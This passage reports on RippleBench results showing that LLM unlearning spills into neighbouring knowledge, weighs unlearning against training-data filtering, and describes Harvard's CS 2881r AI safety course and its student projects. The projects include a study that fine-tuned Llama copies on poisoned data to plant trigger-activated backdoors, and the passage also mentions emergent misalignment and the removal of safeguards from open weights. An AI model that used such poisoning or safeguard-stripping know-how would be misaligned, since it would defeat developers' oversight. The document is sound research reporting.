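To see whether the results were specific to Llama, Rinberg and his co-authors tested ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and RMU on Zephyr-7B. The losses followed nearly the same curve in each model. They suggest that the ripple effect comes from the unlearning method rather than the model. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a method on a small model first, but the evidence covers only two of the eight methods. All the models also answered the same questions, which would make the curves somewhat alike anyway.

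The other main finding, which Rinberg and his co-authors call "the bomb next door", is that the unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model scores 70 percent on everything, while the unlearned model scores 30 percent on WMDP, 50 percent on the closest topics and 66 percent on distant ones. The WMDP score would then exaggerate how much the model had forgotten about the subject, even though the model had also lost knowledge that nobody meant to remove.

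An earlier version of *RippleBench* had 49,247 questions after duplicates were removed. In that version, forgetting depended more on whether a topic came from WMDP than on semantic distance, but Rinberg and his co-authors emphasize the gradual recovery with distance on the larger dataset.

The damage at long distances may be smaller than it looks, because the same article can appear in the search results for many removed topics. Each question counts at seven to eight different distances on average. An article on vaccination might be 600th in the results for ricin and third in the results for smallpox. Since each model had unlearned the whole subject at once, a loss caused by the article's closeness to smallpox would also count as damage at distance 600. Rinberg and his co-authors could have counted each article only at its shortest distance, which would have shown more clearly how far the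 damage spreads, but they chose the average for simplicity.

### Is knowledge next door a failure?

Rinberg and his co-authors think the gap between WMDP and its neighbors arises partly because current methods suppress the surface form of particular examples rather than the concepts behind them. They think words with several meanings also contribute, by making some unrelated topics look close. If they are right, a developer who relies on the WMDP score will overestimate how safe a model is.

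But many of the neighboring questions are harmless, and a good unlearning method should preserve that knowledge. In an example from the paper, the removed topic is viral evolution, and the neighboring question is what kind of organism a group of viruses called Adnaviria infects. The answer is archaea that live in acid, and there is no safety reason for a model to forget that. Even the new questions about the removed topics come from Wikipedia articles, so they often test ordinary encyclopedia knowledge. A model that fails WMDP and passes these questions may be doing what its developer intended.

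The benchmark cannot show which of these two explanations is right, because its questions are not labeled as testing harmful or harmless knowledge. Experts could label a sample, or write new questions that test the same hazardous facts as WMDP in different words. If unlearned models still answered the new questions correctly, that would be good evidence that the forgetting was too narrow.

Scores on the two tests are also hard to compare. In the new questions, the correct answer is B in 37.6 percent of cases and C in 44.1 percent. A model that always chose C would therefore score 44.1 percent without any knowledge of the subject, compared with 25 percent on a balanced four-option test. Some of what looks like remaining knowledge could be a tendency to choose the middle options.

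Rinberg and his co-authors acknowledge that the imbalance matters for absolute scores, but say it does not affect the knowledge-delta because both models answer the same questions. Their argument holds only if unlearning leaves the model's preference for particular letters unchanged. A broken model that always chose A would score 10.2 percent, which would exaggerate how much it had forgotten.

They also argue that the gap is not an artifact of the benchmark, because the workers' accuracy did not fall with distance. But this compares the new questions only with one another, not with the WMDP questions, which may be harder. The gap is also much smaller when they plot the results against embedding similarity instead of search position. Overall, the evidence that unlearning damages neighboring subjects is stronger than the evidence that it leaves the dangerous knowledge in place.

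Some spillover may be welcome. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* describes models that lost harmful knowledge their developers had not included in the unlearning data. But a ripple curve would show this loss in the same way as a loss of useful medical knowledge.

### The case for removing knowledge, and its premises

Developers usually deal with dangerous requests by training a model to refuse them. The model still has the knowledge, and a user who gets past the refusal can get at it. Unlearning is attractive because a model cannot reveal or misuse what it does not know, whatever the user asks and whatever the model itself might be trying to do. For this to make a model safe, several things have to be true:

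1. The danger comes from particular knowledge in the model.
2. The developer can specify that knowledge.
3. Unlearning really removes it.
4. The model cannot reconstruct it or obtain it elsewhere.
5. The benefit is worth the harmless knowledge lost along the way.

Some risks depend more on knowledge than others. A lack of specialist knowledge could plausibly hinder someone trying to make a biological weapon. Knowledge matters less if the worry is that a model has the wrong values. Barez and colleagues argue that values emerge from a model's broader knowledge and abilities, so a developer cannot reliably correct them by removing selected facts.

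Specifying which knowledge to remove is difficult because much of it has legitimate uses. Cybersecurity professionals need detailed information about software vulnerabilities to fix them, but attackers can use the same information. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise that specification several times as they discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear. Even after unlearning, knowledge that developers thought they had removed has often proved recoverable.

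Reconstruction is the most fundamental objection, since it would apply even to perfect removal. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as an individual fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost one dangerous procedure may still know enough general chemistry or programming to work out an equivalent. They present this as a possibility, and how often it happens will depend on the model, since one that reasons better needs to remember less. The objection is therefore weaker for a model like Llama3-8B than for the most capable models, which are also the ones that developers worry about most.

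Removal may still help, since reconstructing missing knowledge may take skill and time, and a user without expertise may not notice the model's mistakes. But because the knowledge can be reconstructed, a developer cannot treat a low WMDP score as proof that the capability is gone.

Bogen and colleagues add that removing information from a generative AI model does not guarantee anything about its outputs, because the model generalizes beyond its training data. They distinguish removal from *suppression*, which means preventing certain outputs, for example with a filter that checks the model's answers. Suppression is closer to the goal of most safety policies, but it also has limits. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on what someone later does with it, which neither the model nor the filter can control. Bogen and colleagues compare generative AI to the personal computer, which people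 can use to commit fraud or to write a musical. They doubt that unlearning will ever ensure full legal compliance, though they think it can have limited benefits.

Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge, and the ripple curves help to measure this loss. Some of these losses could make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognize and avoid them. The losses can also add up with repeated unlearning, since each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded.

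Researchers have not settled whether unlearning is the right way to think about these problems. In the program for *Beyond Algorithms*, a two-day workshop at the Vector Institute in July 2026, CleverHans asked participants whether unlearning was "the most appropriate framework" for the concerns of the people it is supposed to serve. Nicolas Papernot, who had hosted Rinberg at the institute in 2022, was due to open the workshop.

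### Filtering the data before training

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. Models trained on filtered data are the closest thing knowledge unlearning has to a retrained model to aim for, and Lee and colleagues used them as their standard for resistance to relearning. The developer still has to decide what counts as dangerous, but doesn't have to find a way to remove it from the weights.

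Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on filtering in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Two research groups reported in 2025 that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk. Kyle O'Brien, the review's second author, led one of those studies. Other researchers found that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues suggest that implementation details may matter a lot, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to filter it.

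So far, filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering. It has been less successful with narrow scientific topics and with general tendencies such as toxicity, though developers would usually prefer to remove a narrow topic and keep the field around it. Filtering out an entire field gives more lasting protection against misuse, but it also removes more useful knowledge, as the stronger unlearning methods did in the ripple tests.

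O'Brien's group filtered training data using less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model, although their filter also discarded many harmless documents. Correcting a filtering mistake can take much more computation, since a developer may discover it only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. It is unclear whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, need stricter filters.

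*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a forum post, presents filtering as a fallback in case removal proves too hard, and expresses doubt that a filter could catch enough. Casper and colleagues give more weight to filtering because knowledge is so hard to remove once a model has learned it. The evidence favors their view for new models, at least where the dangerous knowledge is a fairly distinct field. Unlearning is still useful for existing models and for risks that a developer recognizes only after training.

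Filtering training data does not prevent reconstruction, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a search tool or a prompt. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add output filters and watch for misuse. If it publishes the weights, users can switch off any safeguard outside the model, so the company has to rely much more on the model's lack of dangerous knowledge.

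## Teaching Harvard's first AI safety course

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg and his co-authors asked new questions of models that seemed to have forgotten a subject, and got different results. Rinberg thinks universities should do more of this kind of checking in AI safety, and he became more convinced of this while teaching. In fall 2025 he was head teaching assistant for CS 2881r, Harvard's first AI safety course, alongside Natalie Abreu, Sunny Qin and Hanlin Zhang. He explains how the course worked in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, a LessWrong post for people who want to start a similar course.

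Boaz Barak, who taught the course, also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. While planning the course, he wrote in *Call for suggestions* that he wanted to cover the ways AI could go wrong, including malfunction, misuse, arms races and loss of control. The syllabus, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), includes sessions on how developers train language models, how attackers get around safeguards, whether models deceive their developers, and how AI could affect the economy and warfare. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, a post from September 2025, Barak called the course a "tasting menu" because many of its topics deserve a course of their own.

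### Admission and assignments

The class met once a week for nearly three hours. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak explained that he capped enrollment to keep discussion manageable and because computing resources were limited. Harvard and MIT students could apply by completing "homework zero", for which they had to replicate a result on emergent misalignment. This is the finding that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Applicants could claim up to $40 for computing costs.

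According to Rinberg, 274 people filled out an interest form and about 70 took the course. The staff chose the students by homework score, interest and background. About half were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students.

For the midterm, students replicated one of five suggested papers and added a small change, such as a different model, dataset or style of prompt. For the final project, most worked in groups of two to four. They could extend a replication or start more open-ended research. For open-ended research, the staff also graded the literature review and the case for why the work would matter. Each group had to write a one-page proposal and meet a teaching assistant. They handed in a paper of five to ten pages on December 3 and presented a poster a week later.

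Barak reimbursed about $50 per group for the midterm and up to about $500 for each final project. With about 23 final projects, the maximum for these was around $11,500, and Rinberg reports that most students spent much less than they were allowed. Staff time was probably scarcer than money. Most groups wanted to meet Rinberg because he was the assistant most concerned about AI safety, and he had to limit each meeting strictly to 30 minutes.

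Nearly every week, about four students also gave a 15-minute presentation on an experiment related to the lecture. The experiment suggested for the first week tested the reverse of emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning a model on the answers of a model with a "good persona" to see whether the good behavior spreads. Barak had worried that a week or so was too short for an experiment, but was pleasantly surprised. He also valued hearing about failed attempts, which researchers usually leave out of papers. Rinberg liked the idea, but thought this part of the course most needed more structure. Because the presentations took a lot of work and earned no credit, he suggested giving extra credit for them or letting them replace the midterm.

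### What the students found

Rinberg gave students a long list of project ideas, and about five projects came from it. One of his interests was model fingerprinting, which means identifying which model wrote a text when you can only prompt the model and read its answers. Two groups worked on this, and Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) summarizes their results.

One group collected answers from seven major language models to 4,410 prompts, turned the answers into embeddings, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. The classifier was right 89 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for random guessing. It also worked on model versions that were not in its training data.

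A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to answer them differently. The other group, Bryan Lim, Ian Moore, Valerio Pepe and Julia Shephard, therefore generated new questions automatically. One version of their method could tell GPT-4.1 from Llama-3.2-3B at least 90 percent of the time. That is much easier than the first group's task because it involves only two models, one far smaller than the other.

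Another project tested Anthropic's claim that its models can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. The students reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which named the concept correctly 20 percent of the time, but the result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The model was better at judging how strongly they had inserted the concept, with an accuracy of up to 70 percent.

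Another project, closer to Rinberg's research on training data, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The students fine-tuned 175 copies of the same Llama model with different shares of poisoned examples. The backdoor worked half the time when about 3.6 percent of the data was poisoned. Near that threshold, identical data produced a backdoor in some training runs but not in others. This variation illustrates why *Attribute-to-Delete* compares groups of models instead of a single unlearned model with a single retrained one.

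### What Rinberg concluded

Rinberg writes that many AI safety papers have the flavor of "we tried a thing and it worked". He considers them valuable, but thinks academics can help by finding out when the results break and how specific the claims are. The introspection project supports this, since part of the result held up and part was fragile. But a few weeks and a small budget limited what the project could show. Anthropic's claim was about much larger models, so fragility in a model with eight billion parameters is only weak evidence against it.

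He also recommends replication as an assignment because reproducing a paper's main figure is hard to do but fairly easy to check. The required change means students can't simply run a coding agent on the paper's existing code, though he expects AI tools may eventually make this too easy as well. The course only partly supports his claim that checking is easy, since one group didn't know how closely its results had to match the original and had to ask shortly before the deadline. The open-ended projects must have been harder to grade because they had no original figure to compare with.

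The best-supported recommendation is to start the final projects earlier. Students had only about a month, from early November to early December, and they asked for more time in both surveys. The syllabus had left the assignments undecided, and one student wrote that the projects were a surprise and required teamwork they had not planned for.

Rinberg thinks a similar course could work well without famous guest lecturers. The 2025 course can't show this, because it had famous guests throughout and students often named them as its greatest strength. The projects were also popular, which gives his view some indirect support, since other universities could copy them without Barak's contacts. A better test would be a course with the same assignments and less well-known speakers.

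He is more cautious about undergraduate courses. Grades mattered little and instructions were sometimes vague, so the course relied on students wanting to learn and giving the staff the benefit of the doubt. Half the class were undergraduates, so the approach seems to depend on students' motivation rather than their degree.

Rinberg also values making students' work visible outside the university. The staff put papers and posters online, and students published 11 posts on LessWrong. Few readers seem to have responded to the posts. On LessWrong's *CS 2881r* page, six of them have between 1 and 15 points, while Barak's mid-course post has 109. The students' posts may still help them when they apply for research jobs.

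### What the students thought

Harvard's official evaluation, the *2025 Fall Individual Report*, has responses from 44 of 65 students, though not all of them answered every question. The scores are out of five:

| Question | Responses | Course | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |

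The overall score is 0.44 above the department's average. The standard error of the mean is about 0.15, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The feedback score is slightly below average, and comments on the feedback range from "thorough and helpful" to "Barely any feedback". Of 32 students who said whether the course had affected their plans for study or work, 18 answered "quite a bit" or "very much so".

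The staff also ran an informal survey, which 21 of 69 students answered. Rinberg had ChatGPT summarize the responses and edited the result very little. The summary is favorable and similar to the official report, but it uses phrases such as "many students" without giving numbers.

Students complained about the course's organization in both surveys. They wanted grading rubrics and deadlines earlier, and they disliked following the course across Slack, Google Forms, a reading platform called Perusall and a separate website. Rinberg accepts that the rubrics were sometimes late and recommends sharing them sooner. One student wrote that a single hardworking teaching assistant had devised the assignments while the rest of the staff were "rather tuned-out". Another complained that the assistants were not present enough, but named Rinberg as an exception. These are individual comments, but they are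 consistent with his warning that the course took a great deal of his time.

Several students also wanted more technical depth, such as problem sets or more lectures on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Ten of 32 rated the course easy or very easy, and five rated it difficult. In September, Barak had already worried that students would get too little hands-on experience if the lectures became too philosophical.

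The sharpest criticism was that the course treated the AI industry's safety work "as gospel". The student who wrote this wanted more time to question the guest speakers and thought that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Similar wording appears under several questions in the official report, probably from the same student, but some respondents to the informal survey also wanted more critical discussion. However, 27 of 29 students agreed that they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. Students may have felt free to disagree but had little time to do so.

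All these ratings come from people who had chosen the course and passed its entry task. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, one student says a book on AI alignment sparked their interest over the summer, and another says AI's progress in competitive mathematics drew them to the subject. The survey results provide little evidence of how students without that interest would respond.

### The objection about OpenAI

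A commenter on Rinberg's post welcomed the course but worried about its closeness to OpenAI. The company has written that it wants to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build more capable versions of itself. The commenter compared the danger to that of creating mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. They feared that courses like this one would dismiss these concerns and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies.

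Another commenter replied that the connection was acceptable as long as the instructor made clear that working for a leading AI company is controversial and that many reasonable people consider these companies' work highly irresponsible. The commenter "somewhat" trusted that Barak had handled this reasonably. They were more concerned that people who are very worried about AI rarely get to teach such courses because of how computer science departments select their staff.

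The course did devote a whole session to recursive self-improvement. Qin, Khan and Liu, three students who wrote notes on the session, described the idea as central to debates about how fast AI could advance. Most of the assigned reading was about whether AI could accelerate its own development and by how much. The first commenter cared about a separate question, whether companies should attempt this at all.

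In the syllabus, Barak declared a potential conflict of interest, invited students to raise any problem with him or with Harvard, and wrote that he would be glad to see graduates work for OpenAI's competitors. In his mid-course post, he admitted that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and was not sure how well he was handling the conflict. Of the 11 guest lecturers named in the syllabus and post, four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. The other three came from Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which study risks from AI and do not build leading models.

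This answers the worry that students would hear only OpenAI's view, but eight of the 11 worked for companies that develop leading models, which gives some weight to the student's complaint about industry work. Declaring a conflict of interest also doesn't fully meet the second commenter's condition, because students could learn where Barak works without hearing why many people object to it. Students still left with different opinions. One called AI safety "the world's most important problem now", while another continued to see AI as a normal technology whose main near-term harms would be job losses, scams and cyberattacks.

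### The second year and other universities

In the course evaluation, one student doubted that Harvard would ever offer the course again, but it returned in fall 2026. Barak (2026) has published students' notes on lectures by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones and by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Recursive self-improvement again had its own lecture. The notes on the economics lecture link to code for an experiment, so experiments seem to have remained part of the format. The second year also had prominent guests, so neither year tests Rinberg's view that the format can work without them.

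The Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a shared graduate course, lists Barak's lecture notes from the Harvard course as a resource, along with those of Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto and Lionel Levine at Cornell. The Fields course has its own, more mathematical syllabus.

Rinberg wrote that he had begun talking with people who wanted to start similar courses. In the comments, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invited faculty and graduate students at other research universities to apply for possible help with administrative costs. It is unclear whether any university has started a course with that money.
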